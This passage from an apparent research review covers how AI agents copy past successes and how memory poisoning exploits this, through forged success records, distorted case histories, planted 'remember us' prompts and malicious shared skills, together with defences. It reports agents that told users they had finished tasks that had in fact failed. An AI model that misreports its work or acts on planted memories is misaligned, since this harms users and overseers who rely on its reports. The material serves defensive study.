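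### Lucky and unlucky results

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how 11 current models respond to a single success or failure, which may be due to chance. Each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, offered a choice of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

Nakayashiki then wrote an account of one more run, in which one of the tools succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

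After the better tool failed through bad luck, models that had read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that had read an irrelevant note. After the worse tool succeeded through good luck, the lesson made almost no difference. Models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

After the unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. The effect was about four times as large when the log did not rule out a broken tool.

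The models had hundreds of earlier results to compare with a lucky success. An agent lacks this protection if it retrieves one successful run with no count of how often the same steps failed.

### Successes that go out of date

Even a procedure that really worked can stop working. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in small calendar, to-do and email programs, and changed one detail between tasks without telling the agent. For example, they renamed the calendar's field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests".

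The calendar's current instructions listed the new name, and agents without earlier experience mostly used it. Agents that had already scheduled an event often used the old name. When they did, the calendar accepted the request but saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

| Instructions available to the agent | No experience | Experience that still applied | Outdated experience |
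|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

This is stronger evidence of copying than the similarity scores, because the old field name was wrong for the new task. The second row also shows that experience is most valuable when the instructions don't explain what a setting means. An agent on its own then has to guess the value, while an agent with a valid record can copy the right one.

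More practice made the agents less careful. With complete instructions, the success rate after a change fell from 46% for agents with one earlier task to 26% for agents with ten. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete instructions, the agent reported finishing the job.

The critical learners in Enquist and colleagues' model avoid this problem by exploring when a copied behaviour fails, but the AI agents in these tests rarely discovered the failure. When they used the old method and then looked at what the program had saved, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs. Telling agents to check the saved result raised success to 91% with complete instructions and 69% with incomplete ones, but more than doubled the number of calls to the AI model. Telling them that the program had changed barely helped.

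Agents can also pick up the habit of checking their results from a record. Xu and colleagues gave some agents a handwritten record in which the earlier agent had checked its result. Of these agents, 84% checked their own results, compared with 30% of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. Copying the whole routine, including the check, helped them succeed more often after a change (88%, compared with 46%).

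### Copying other agents in a game of chance

The agents described so far learned mainly from their own experience. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied agents that could copy each other.

Their first experiment used a 25-armed bandit, a game in which players repeatedly choose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Each payoff depends partly on luck, as with the slot machines that give the game its name. Ten agents played 100 rounds. Before choosing in each round, an agent could look at what one other agent had last chosen and earned.

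Looking and choosing both used tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Each agent had a limited number of tokens per round, and an agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

To check that watching others could help, Jha and colleagues first tested a simple algorithm that doesn't use a language model. It estimates each option's payoff, adds a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus keeps it from settling on one option too early. A version that could also watch other players earned about 0.26 more per round than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner.

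None of the three language models clearly benefited.

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could watch others | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Only GPT-OSS-20B's drop in reward per token was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The other two models received about as much reward as before but tended to use more tokens.

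In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option that GPT-OSS-20B's agents copied had a higher average payoff than the best one they had found alone, so they did not lose out by copying bad options. But as more agents settled on the same good options, the group tried fewer of the others and was less likely to find something better, which is the problem Rogers described.

Some agents also spent too long deciding whether and whom to copy. Qwen agents that could watch others completed a choice in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

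Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In one test, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for making its choice, and more agents completed their choices. In another, they blocked copying on a random 15% of turns and made the agent try an option new to it. GPT-OSS agents then tried more options. But agents that could copy still didn't reliably beat solo agents under the same rules. They also seem to have had trouble weighing what they saw against what they had found themselves.

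### Copying and improving skill files

In the second experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Groups of five agents wrote skill files, instructions that an agent reads before a task. Each task was a request with several precise requirements, such as limits on the answer's format.

Over 49 rounds, each agent could revise a file, test one, copy the file another agent had just used along with its score, or leave its collection unchanged. Jha and colleagues ran six groups per condition with each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They counted all the tokens each group used, including those used to develop a file that others later copied.

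At equal cost, groups that could copy scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo learners with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Copying helped GLM's agents improve sooner, although solo agents caught up by the end. It also reduced the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B's agents used while learning by a third. Part of this reduction came from the experiment's rules, which required agents to test every new revision on 100 examples but let them copy a file without that test.

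Copying also reduced the variety of files. Jha and colleagues traced the five files in use at the end of each run back to the first revisions they came from. Among solo agents, the files had about five separate origins. In groups that could copy, the files had one origin with GPT-OSS-120B and an average of 2.3 with GLM.

Files with a common origin can still differ, because agents keep revising them. A common origin also doesn't prove that agents preferred the best files. GPT-OSS-120B's agents each copied about 18 times, and in a group of five, that much copying could leave all the files with a common origin even if agents chose which ones to copy at random.

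Jha and colleagues made some agents copy exactly four times, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. GLM groups that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points ahead of those that copied early, because waiting gave agents time to make improvements worth copying.

The researchers also tested simple rules for deciding when and whom to copy. One rule favoured sources with good scores, and another chose at random. Both came within about one point of a standard solo method's final accuracy while using less than a quarter of its learning tokens. The score-based rule did not clearly outperform the random one, perhaps because copying soon gave the agents similar files and similar scores, so choosing by score made little difference.

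### Stronger models and shared evidence

Some newer models gain much more from each other. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents from 13 models. The agents in a group all had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each agent could measure each function at only eight points. They shared a message board, but nobody told them to use it or to cooperate.

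The average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943 (1 is perfect) with the board. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.1 each. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and some never posted. In further tests, agents that used the board posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and least when they could make the most measurements themselves. Theories of human social learning predict both patterns.

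These results don't contradict those of Jha and colleagues. The agents with a message board could share their measurements, so each had up to 40 points per function instead of eight. They didn't have to guess which agent was most successful, and they could check another agent's measurements against their own. Eichhorn and colleagues compared scores, whereas Jha and colleagues asked whether copying was worth the tokens it used. But the differences between the 13 models suggest that more capable models learn better from others, so Jha and colleagues' results may not apply to the strongest ones.

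### Success on the wrong measure

Other researchers have copied successful agents automatically instead of letting agents choose whom to copy. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave 20 agents arithmetic problems and paid them for answering. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

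In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for every token they wrote but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents in the second market that worked through the arithmetic step by step were more accurate but made less money because they wrote more. As the covariance rule predicts, copying the most profitable agents reduced accuracy, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers.

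Pilgrim and colleagues also measured how much variety disappears when agents are replaced at random, and found that an average of 6.7 of the 20 original lines of descent survived. In the market that charged for tokens, about as many agents were replaced in each round, but only 1.3 lines survived. Random replacement was therefore enough to remove most of the lines, and copying the most profitable agents removed most of the rest.

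What succeeds for one agent can also harm the group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who choose an AI assistant and tell it to act either selfishly or for the common good. When people copied the choices of those who earned more, selfish assistants came to dominate the larger groups, and total earnings fell. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents saw how others sharing the same resource had fared. They could also punish each other and vote on rules, so it is hard to tell how much they learned by imitating success.

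None of these experiments tested prestige bias by telling agents that a source was famous or widely copied. Jha and colleagues always listed the other agents in the same order, so they can't tell whether an agent preferred certain peers or just certain places on the list. A better test would be to assign popularity at random, as in the arrowhead game, and check whether agents copy the sources that seem popular.

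### Which conditions for useful copying the agents met

Even without an attacker, the agents met only some of the conditions under which the models favour copying.

| Condition | Did the agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| The indicator goes with what works | Yes with known answers, but only partly when agents graded themselves |
| Somebody already has a good solution | Usually |
| Learning alone is costly | Often, especially with incomplete instructions |
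| The learner faces the same task as the role model | Not reliably, because tasks can look alike but need different solutions, and programs change |
| The whole routine does more good than harm | Sometimes, but agents also stored useless or harmful steps |
| Learners allow for luck | Some models did when they had a long log of results |
| Enough learners judge or explore for themselves | Often not, when language models decided how much to copy |
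| Success counts for enough relative to popularity | Unknown |

Better success labels would help with the first condition, and checking each new result would catch many outdated procedures, but neither would keep a group exploring. GPT-OSS-20B agents usually copied options that were better than their own, yet their group still earned less than agents working alone.

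## Security experiments with forged success records

The agents in the previous tests stored bad records because they or their judges made mistakes. Security researchers study memory poisoning, in which someone deliberately gets false or misleading content into an agent's lasting memory to change its later behaviour. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists invented records of past successes as one of six kinds of memory poisoning.

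A forger can plant records without direct access to the store, because agents read web pages, emails and files from strangers during ordinary work, and many save some of what they read. Dash and colleagues point out that agent systems typically save whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first. In their tests of two agent programs, about half of the attempts to plant content in memory succeeded.

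### Ten forged records among 110

Srivastava and He tested forged success records on DataInterpreter, the data-analysis agent, running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their forger can give the agent a document to read, such as the notes that come with a shared project, but can't edit the agent's store of records. The agent may run code it finds in documents, so a document can cause it to add records to its own store.

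The test store held 110 records, 100 of which described sound practice. The other ten described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or sending data to an outside server, but were labeled as validated and safe. Srivastava and He searched the store with 12 ordinary requests about tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports. The searches returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were forged.

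Each forged record came up in searches 2.3 times on average, compared with 0.25 times for each sound one. The forged records ranked high because they resembled common requests. The agent's two search methods also helped the forger, because a record has to rank high in only one of them.

At this share of forgeries, under the break-even rule from the section on misleading models, copying is worthwhile only if the harm from following a forged record is less than 25/23, or about 1.09, times the benefit of following a genuine one. If a genuine record saves an hour of work, a forged one must waste less than about 65 minutes. A shortcut that sends a customer's data to a stranger could do far more harm than that.

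This calculation assumes that the agent copies whatever it retrieves. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but their figures measure only how often the agent retrieved the records.

The 47.9% figure is also specific to a small test. The researchers wrote both the records and the requests by hand, and several requests were about the same subjects as the forged records. The forgeries were mixed with only a hundred sound records, whereas a busy agent might have thousands. Srivastava and He add that their forger knew which documents the agent would read.

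### From retrieval to behaviour

A retrieved record does harm only if the model acts on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They planted an instruction once, in something the agent read during one task, then followed the agent through later tasks with five different memory systems. Because they planted instructions rather than success records, their results are only a rough guide to forged successes.

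With GPT-5.6 Luna and a simple planted text, the memory often returned the planted content, but the agent usually didn't act on it. In four of the five memory systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 23% of the later tasks in which the content came up, and in the fifth it did so in 14%. After an automatic procedure refined the text for each system, these rates rose to between 29% and 64%.

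If an agent acted on only a quarter of the forged records it retrieved, but still benefited from every genuine one, the break-even limit in Srivastava and He's test would rise from 1.09 to about 4.3. That is still low for an agent that handles private data.

A longer history of genuine records also weakens the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 unrelated conversations, the planted content came up less often in all five systems, and in one it no longer affected any later task. The 47.9% figure would probably also be lower in a large store, unless the forger added more records.

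Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, measured how forged success records affect behaviour by applying Srivastava and He's method to a GPT-4o agent that solves school maths problems. The attack succeeded on 52.6% of the test problems, and accuracy fell by 48 percentage points. So forged successes can change what an agent does as well as what it retrieves, at least for this agent and these tasks.

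### Five kinds of interference

The most systematic experiments are in *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026). In their main agent, a language model reads a handful of past cases and writes a general rule of at most 120 words. The same model later makes decisions using only that rule, not the cases themselves.

The researchers used invented scenarios in which one action is right under specific conditions and another is right otherwise. For example, a customer-support agent gets an alert about two tickets that look like duplicates. It should merge them if both come from the same verified account and concern the same order. Otherwise, it should keep them separate and ask for proof of identity. An agent that has learned to merge all apparent duplicates could combine the conversations of two strangers.

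Pan and colleagues interfered with the memory in five ways:

- **Wrong rule:** They wrote a bad rule straight into the memory.
- **Invented cases:** They replaced some genuine cases with invented ones in which the wrong action had supposedly succeeded. On average, three of the four cases were invented.
- **Stretched context:** They used only genuine cases, but chose the mix of situations so that an action with limited use seemed right everywhere.
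- **Selective keeping:** The agent kept four genuine cases from a pool of about nine, and the researchers chose which four.
- **Reordering:** The agent learned from the same six genuine cases in both conditions, but in the misleading one, the cases that favoured the wrong action came last.

Pan and colleagues counted only *eligible* questions, which the model answered correctly both without any memory and with a memory formed from undistorted cases. They excluded the rest because the model might have answered those wrong even without interference. The attack success rate is the share of eligible questions for which the distorted memory made the model choose the specific wrong action the researchers intended.

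This rule excludes questions that an agent can answer only with help from its memory. An agent has the most reason to copy on these questions, so the experiment doesn't show how badly forged records would mislead it when copying is most useful. On average, about 96% of multiple-choice questions were eligible, but only 68% of questions that the models answered in their own words.

The multiple-choice results were as follows.

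| Model | Wrong rule | Invented cases | Stretched context | Selective keeping | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
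| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |

Invented cases changed between 19% and 79% of eligible decisions, depending on the model. When the models answered in their own words, the range was 25% to 83%. With undistorted memories, every model made errors on fewer than 4% of questions. The results were similar when the researchers rebuilt the agent with different software.

The models' eligible questions differed slightly, so the table is not a strict ranking, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on invented cases is large. In a further analysis, Sonnet read the invented cases and then wrote a rule that favoured the wrong action for 24% of the questions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek. When the rule favoured the wrong action, both models usually followed it, Sonnet 70% of the time and DeepSeek 92%. Much of Sonnet's resistance therefore seems to come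 from writing such rules less often.

Pan and colleagues also tested invented cases in a store more like DataInterpreter's, which keeps each case separately and retrieves the two closest matches. The invented cases changed 50.2% of 219 eligible decisions. They made up 83.5% of the retrieved cases, compared with 47.9% for the forgeries in Srivastava and He's test, so the effect might be smaller at that lower share.

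### Genuine successes that mislead

Averaged over the six models, invented cases changed 55% of eligible decisions. Stretching the context of genuine cases changed 62%, selectively keeping them changed 67%, and reordering them changed 68%. An agent can therefore be badly misled even if every success in its memory really happened. The tests used different numbers of cases, so the averages don't show that one kind of interference is inherently worse than another.

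Selectively keeping records works because the agent can't see the records that were left out. Similarly, a learner who heard only about the good days of hunters who wear charcoal would conclude that charcoal helps them hunt.

When Pan and colleagues gave the agent the whole pool of cases instead of the misleading four, DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of correct decisions rose from 28.8% to 96.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 47.6% to 93.7%. The whole pool was larger as well as more balanced, but a shortage of cases can't explain the errors, because the models answered the same questions correctly after learning from an undistorted selection of four.

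Agents misled by a stretched context made almost all their mistakes outside the situation in which the action had worked. DeepSeek chose correctly on 99.4% of questions about that situation, but on only 26.7% of questions about other situations. For Sonnet, the figures were 100% and 52%. A developer who tested such a memory only on familiar cases would therefore miss almost all the mistakes.

The effect of reordering came largely from the last case. DeepSeek chose the wrong action 65.8% of the time when the last case favoured that action and the others were in random order, compared with 9.4% when the last case favoured the right action. How much the order mattered also depended on how the agent updated its rule.

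| How the agent forms its rule | DeepSeek V4 Flash misled | Claude Sonnet 5 misled |
|---|---|---|
| Revises the rule after each case | 53.7% | 33.5% |
| Rewrites the rule after each case, using all cases so far | 52.3% | 14.2% |
| Gives newer cases more weight | 99.3% | 58.0% |
| Reads all the cases together | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Reading all the cases together almost eliminated the problem, but there were only six. An agent with thousands of records may not be able to read them all at once. In the store that kept cases separately, order had no effect because the agent never merged the cases into a rule.

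An outsider can't usually choose which genuine records an agent keeps. But if a store keeps only the most recent successes, someone who controls when tasks finish can determine which records remain. Pan and colleagues simulated this and reproduced all 144 of the misleading selections they tried. The simulation assumed complete control over the timing, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

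A developer's rules for deleting old records also select which records remain, but this selection doesn't have to be harmful, as Xiong and colleagues found with their health-records agent. Pan and colleagues made their selections in order to mislead, so their results are closer to a worst case.

*MemIncept* describes groups of planted records that look harmless individually but mislead an agent when it reads them together.

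### Correct solutions that do not transfer

Wang and colleagues studied an attack in which someone with only ordinary user access gives the agent cases to learn from. Each case must use a method that gives the right answer there but solves less than a small fraction ε of ordinary tasks.

Adding instead of multiplying, for example, gives the right answer for 2 × 2 but the wrong one for almost every other product. Someone who checked a record of the 2 × 2 calculation would find no mistake in it.

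The researchers gave GPT-4o agents ten cases in each of three areas, and varied what the cases contained.

| Contents of the cases | Maths | Medicine | Using software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Problem and solution | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Problem, solution and a warning of severe harm | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Solutions alone had little effect, and warnings about what could go wrong accounted for most of the effect. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the cases describe disasters that supposedly followed when an agent used the ordinary method. One agent that had read about trips ruined by storms began checking the weather before every booking, even for an indoor business meeting.

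This is closer to avoiding failure than to copying success. The second row is the better test of success-copying, and it shows a much weaker effect than Pan and colleagues found with genuine cases, possibly because a language model can already do school maths and has little need for an odd method from its memory. In Pan and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to choose between several fairly plausible actions.

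Two further results from Wang and colleagues agree with the other experiments. The planted cases had little effect when they were a small share of what the agent learned from, and a much larger effect when they were all it learned from. Agents that wrote a general lesson from the cases were also misled more often than agents that only saw the cases (52.0% versus 34.3% in medicine).

More capable models were not safer. The attack succeeded on 30.6% of maths problems with GPT-4o-mini and on 59.1% with the larger GPT-4o. It also lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-5.4, running in an agent called OpenClaw, from 98.9% to 28.6% in maths and from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine.

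### Screening records

The simplest defence is to inspect records before the agent saves or uses them. Pan and colleagues tested five defences:

- A **keyword filter** rejects text that contains phrases typical of planted commands.
- **Memory sanitisation** deletes or rewrites suspicious sentences.
- A **language-model judge** decides whether each record is fit to store.
- **Task Shield** works later, when the agent uses its memory. It checks whether the remembered instructions and the agent's answer serve the user's task.
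- **A-MemGuard** compares the conclusions that different records lead to, and sets aside the records that disagree with the rest.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Defence | Wrong rule | Invented cases | Stretched context | Selective keeping | Reordering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
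| Memory sanitisation | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Language-model judge | 30.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

The best defence, A-MemGuard, lowered the average from 58.8% to 50.6%, almost entirely by reducing the effect of reordering. With Claude Sonnet 5, the best defence was the language-model judge, which lowered the average only from 35.2% to 32.3%.

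The test was hard for the defences. Every defence that needed a language model used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The researchers had to adapt Task Shield and A-MemGuard to an agent that neither was designed for. No defence could find out where a record had come from or check whether the event it described had happened.

Wang and colleagues got much better results from a language model that checked what users wrote and the memories for harmful, false or illogical content.

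| Attack | Success without defence | Success with the language-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and He's forged successes | 52.6% | 5.4% |
| AgentPoison | 46.3% | 5.7% |
| MINJA | 68.9% | 14.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' own attack | 59.1% | 40.3% |

AgentPoison and MINJA are earlier attacks that also plant harmful records in an agent's memory. A simpler filter on users' messages barely affected the forged success records, which still worked 50.6% of the time.

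The two studies differ mainly in what the bad records look like. When a record recommends skipping a safety check, any reader can see that the advice is wrong, whatever the record's label. But a record of two merged support tickets looks normal, and to spot the problem a reader would have to know that the event never happened or that the next case is different. Screening therefore works best against procedures that are obviously bad.

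In Wang and colleagues' test, the check reduced the rate at which forged successes got into the memory from 100% to 8.6%. If it worked equally well in Srivastava and He's store, and genuine records replaced the deleted ones, about 2 of the 48 retrieved records would be forged, and the break-even limit would rise from 1.09 to about 23.

Srivastava and He suggest screening records at retrieval as well. The system would rank each record by

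α × (similarity to the new task) − β × (estimated risk),

where α and β set how much each counts, and would discard any record whose risk was too high. They did not test this. Screening at retrieval has one advantage over screening at storage, which is that the checker can see the new task and may notice that the old procedure doesn't fit it. The disadvantage is that the system has to repeat the check for every task.

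### Comparing records with each other

A-MemGuard relies on agreement between records, which makes sense if most are genuine and a few forged ones stand out. In Pan and colleagues' tests, however, it often set aside the wrong records. In the tests of stretched context, it set aside 46% of the records in undistorted histories but only 18% in distorted ones.

Records in the undistorted histories disagreed because they came from different situations, which required different actions. The distorted histories were more consistent. Likewise, when three of four cases are invented and agree with each other, the genuine one looks wrong. With Claude Sonnet 5, A-MemGuard raised the success rate of invented cases from 19.1% to 30.7%.

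A forger who can add one record can often add several, so agreement between records is weak evidence unless the records come from independent sources.

Having other agents question each new lesson before the agent stored it worked better in Wang and colleagues' tests. The success rate of their attack fell from 59.1% to 28.9% in maths, from 52.0% to 21.4% in medicine and from 71.9% to 30.7% in tool use. Agents that debate a lesson can draw on their training, while a comparison of stored records is limited to what the store contains.

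### Signed records

Srivastava and He propose digital signatures, which would give each record a verifiable provenance:

1. The system keeps a secret key in a protected part of the computer.
2. When the agent has finished a task and the environment has confirmed the result, the system computes a hash of the request *q* and the steps *R*. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
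3. The system signs the hash with the secret key and stores the signature with the record: σ = Sign(*H*(*q* ‖ *R*), *K*), where ‖ means that the two texts are joined together.
4. When the agent later retrieves the record, the system checks the signature with a matching public key and discards the record if the check fails.

A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so the agent would ignore the ten forged records even if they were already in its store. Srivastava and He did not test this proposal. Pan and colleagues' results are not evidence against it, because none of the defences they tested had information about who wrote a record.

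A valid signature shows that a program with the key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the procedure worked.

In Srivastava and He's scheme, the check in the second step provides the evidence of success, and the signature only preserves it. If the check is as poor as the health-records agent's judgement of its own work, the system will sign many failures, making them look more trustworthy.

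Signatures also don't help when the agent itself writes the bad record. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the agent draws the wrong lesson from cases a user has given it, and its system would sign that lesson like any other. Selective keeping, stretched contexts and reordering would also get past a signature check, because every record involved is genuine. A signed list of all past runs, numbered in order, would at least show whether any were missing.

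The signing program also needs protection. DataInterpreter may run code that it finds in documents, so if any code on the machine can request a signature, code in a forger's document can too. The program should sign a record only if it has monitored the run itself and received the result of the check.

Signatures still help because a forger must then get past the check instead of writing the label directly. In the earlier calculation, removing that option made a large difference, even with an imperfect judge.

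### Running a procedure again before trusting it

A system can also test a stored procedure by running it. Unlike a signature, the test provides evidence about whether the procedure works, regardless of who wrote the record.

A system that tests a method only on the original problem can miss that the method is wrong. Adding instead of multiplying, for example, always gives the right answer to 2 × 2. The methods in Wang and colleagues' attack rarely work on ordinary tasks, so testing them on a few would usually expose them.

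Suppose a sound procedure works on 90% of ordinary tasks and a bad one on 20%. If the system requires success on all three new tasks, the bad procedure passes 0.8% of the time, but the sound one passes only 73%. If two successes are enough, the sound procedure passes 97% of the time and the bad one 10%. The stricter test is better when a bad procedure could do serious damage.

The closest experiment tested another defence by Wang and colleagues, in which the agent searched for a wider range of cases before turning a single case into a rule. Their attack's success rate fell from 59.1% to 37.4% in maths, from 52.0% to 27.4% in medicine and from 71.9% to 46.5% in tool use. The agent didn't necessarily run the method on the cases it found, so a defence that did might work better.

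A trial is only as reliable as the check on its result. Merging two strangers' support tickets, for example, runs without an error, and the harm appears only when one of them reads the other's messages. Dash and colleagues warn that agents that improve their own procedures treat every step that ran without an error as validated. If someone has inserted a harmful step into a procedure, each use makes the step look better established, and the agent may build later steps around it.

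Running an unknown procedure can also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so the system should run it in an isolated copy of the working environment, with invented data and no outside connection. It should then compare everything the procedure changed or tried to send with what the task required. This could catch a procedure that completes the task but also tries to send the data to a stranger.

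## False reputation and planted memories in systems in use

Researchers chose the agents, records and tasks in the security experiments, but reports describe related problems in systems in everyday use. Some companies plant claims about their own trustworthiness in AI assistants' memories. Other people inflate the popularity of a program or a set of instructions so that agents or their owners copy from a bad source.

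### Companies that ask to be remembered

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also include instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first in future. If the assistant complies, it stores the claim and may later treat it as the user's own preference.

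Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the report's summary) from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website.

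These were attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the claim, or whether anyone got worse advice as a result, though it notes that success varied between assistants and over time. It invented the example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud company after clicking such a button. The figures don't show how common the practice is, because Microsoft doesn't give the total number of links it reviewed.

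The prompts that Microsoft published describe a company as authoritative. This is a claim of prestige rather than success, because none of the prompts describes the company as having solved an earlier task. They don't resemble the forged records of completed jobs that researchers planted in DataInterpreter's store. If the assistant's memory doesn't record where the claim came from, the assistant can't later discount it as self-praise.

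### A test on live assistants

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied documents that cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user, for example that she prefers a certain brand. They first attacked several language models in a simulation of an assistant with a memory. They then chose 25 attacks that had worked on a model and repeated them by hand on that model's public website.

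Kimi K2.6 saved the false memory in 22 of 25 cases, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16. The table compares these results with those of the simulation and separates memories about the user's preferences and beliefs from memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files.

| Assistant | Preferences and beliefs: simulation | Preferences and beliefs: website | Actions: simulation | Actions: website |
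|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 99% | 12 of 13 | 97% | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 18 of 19 | 6.5% | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 10 of 13 | 67% | 6 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 12 of 13 | 81% | 10 of 12 |

On the websites, the researchers tried only attacks that had already worked in the simulation, so the results don't measure how often these assistants fall for such attacks overall. If the simulation had matched the websites perfectly, every attack would have succeeded again. In the simulation, only 6.5% of the attacks aimed at actions succeeded against Claude, but all six that the researchers tried on the website did. If the attacks that failed in the simulation would also have failed on the website, the overall success rate against Claude there would be about 6.5%, not 100%.

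Even the simulated rates come from attacks that an automatic search had refined. To learn how often assistants save false memories in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of the documents people give assistants, most of which presumably contain no attack.

The test confirms that the weakness exists in products people use, but it checked only whether the assistant saved the memory, not whether it later acted on it. Gemini's lower count is hard to interpret because in several runs the assistant responded that it could not form memories, although the feature was on, and in others it responded that it had saved a memory that the researchers could not find.

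### Malicious skills in a public library

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read its owner's email, manage a calendar and run programs. Owners can add skills, which are packaged procedures that agents share, from a public library called ClawHub. A skill resembles a record in an experience store because it lets an agent follow steps that somebody else devised, but its publisher doesn't have to show that the steps ever worked.

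In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill in the library, then called ClawdHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the library used download counts to show visitors which skills were safe. O'Reilly added 4,000 false downloads. The Stack reports that the skill reached the top of the download chart, and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

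*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that the firm Koi Security disclosed on 1 February. The attackers gave their skills names like those of popular ones, and inflated download counts and ratings so that the skills appeared above legitimate alternatives. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, the attackers needed only one file and an account more than a week old.

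Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary widely, partly because researchers searched and counted in different ways. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's count of 341, while the security firm Bitdefender found harmful content in about 17% of the skills it analysed. By 5 February, the response team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives only 76, because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name.

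The number of victims is even less certain. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. Some of those may have been fake, and a real download doesn't prove that anyone ran the skill or lost anything.

### Whether people or agents did the copying

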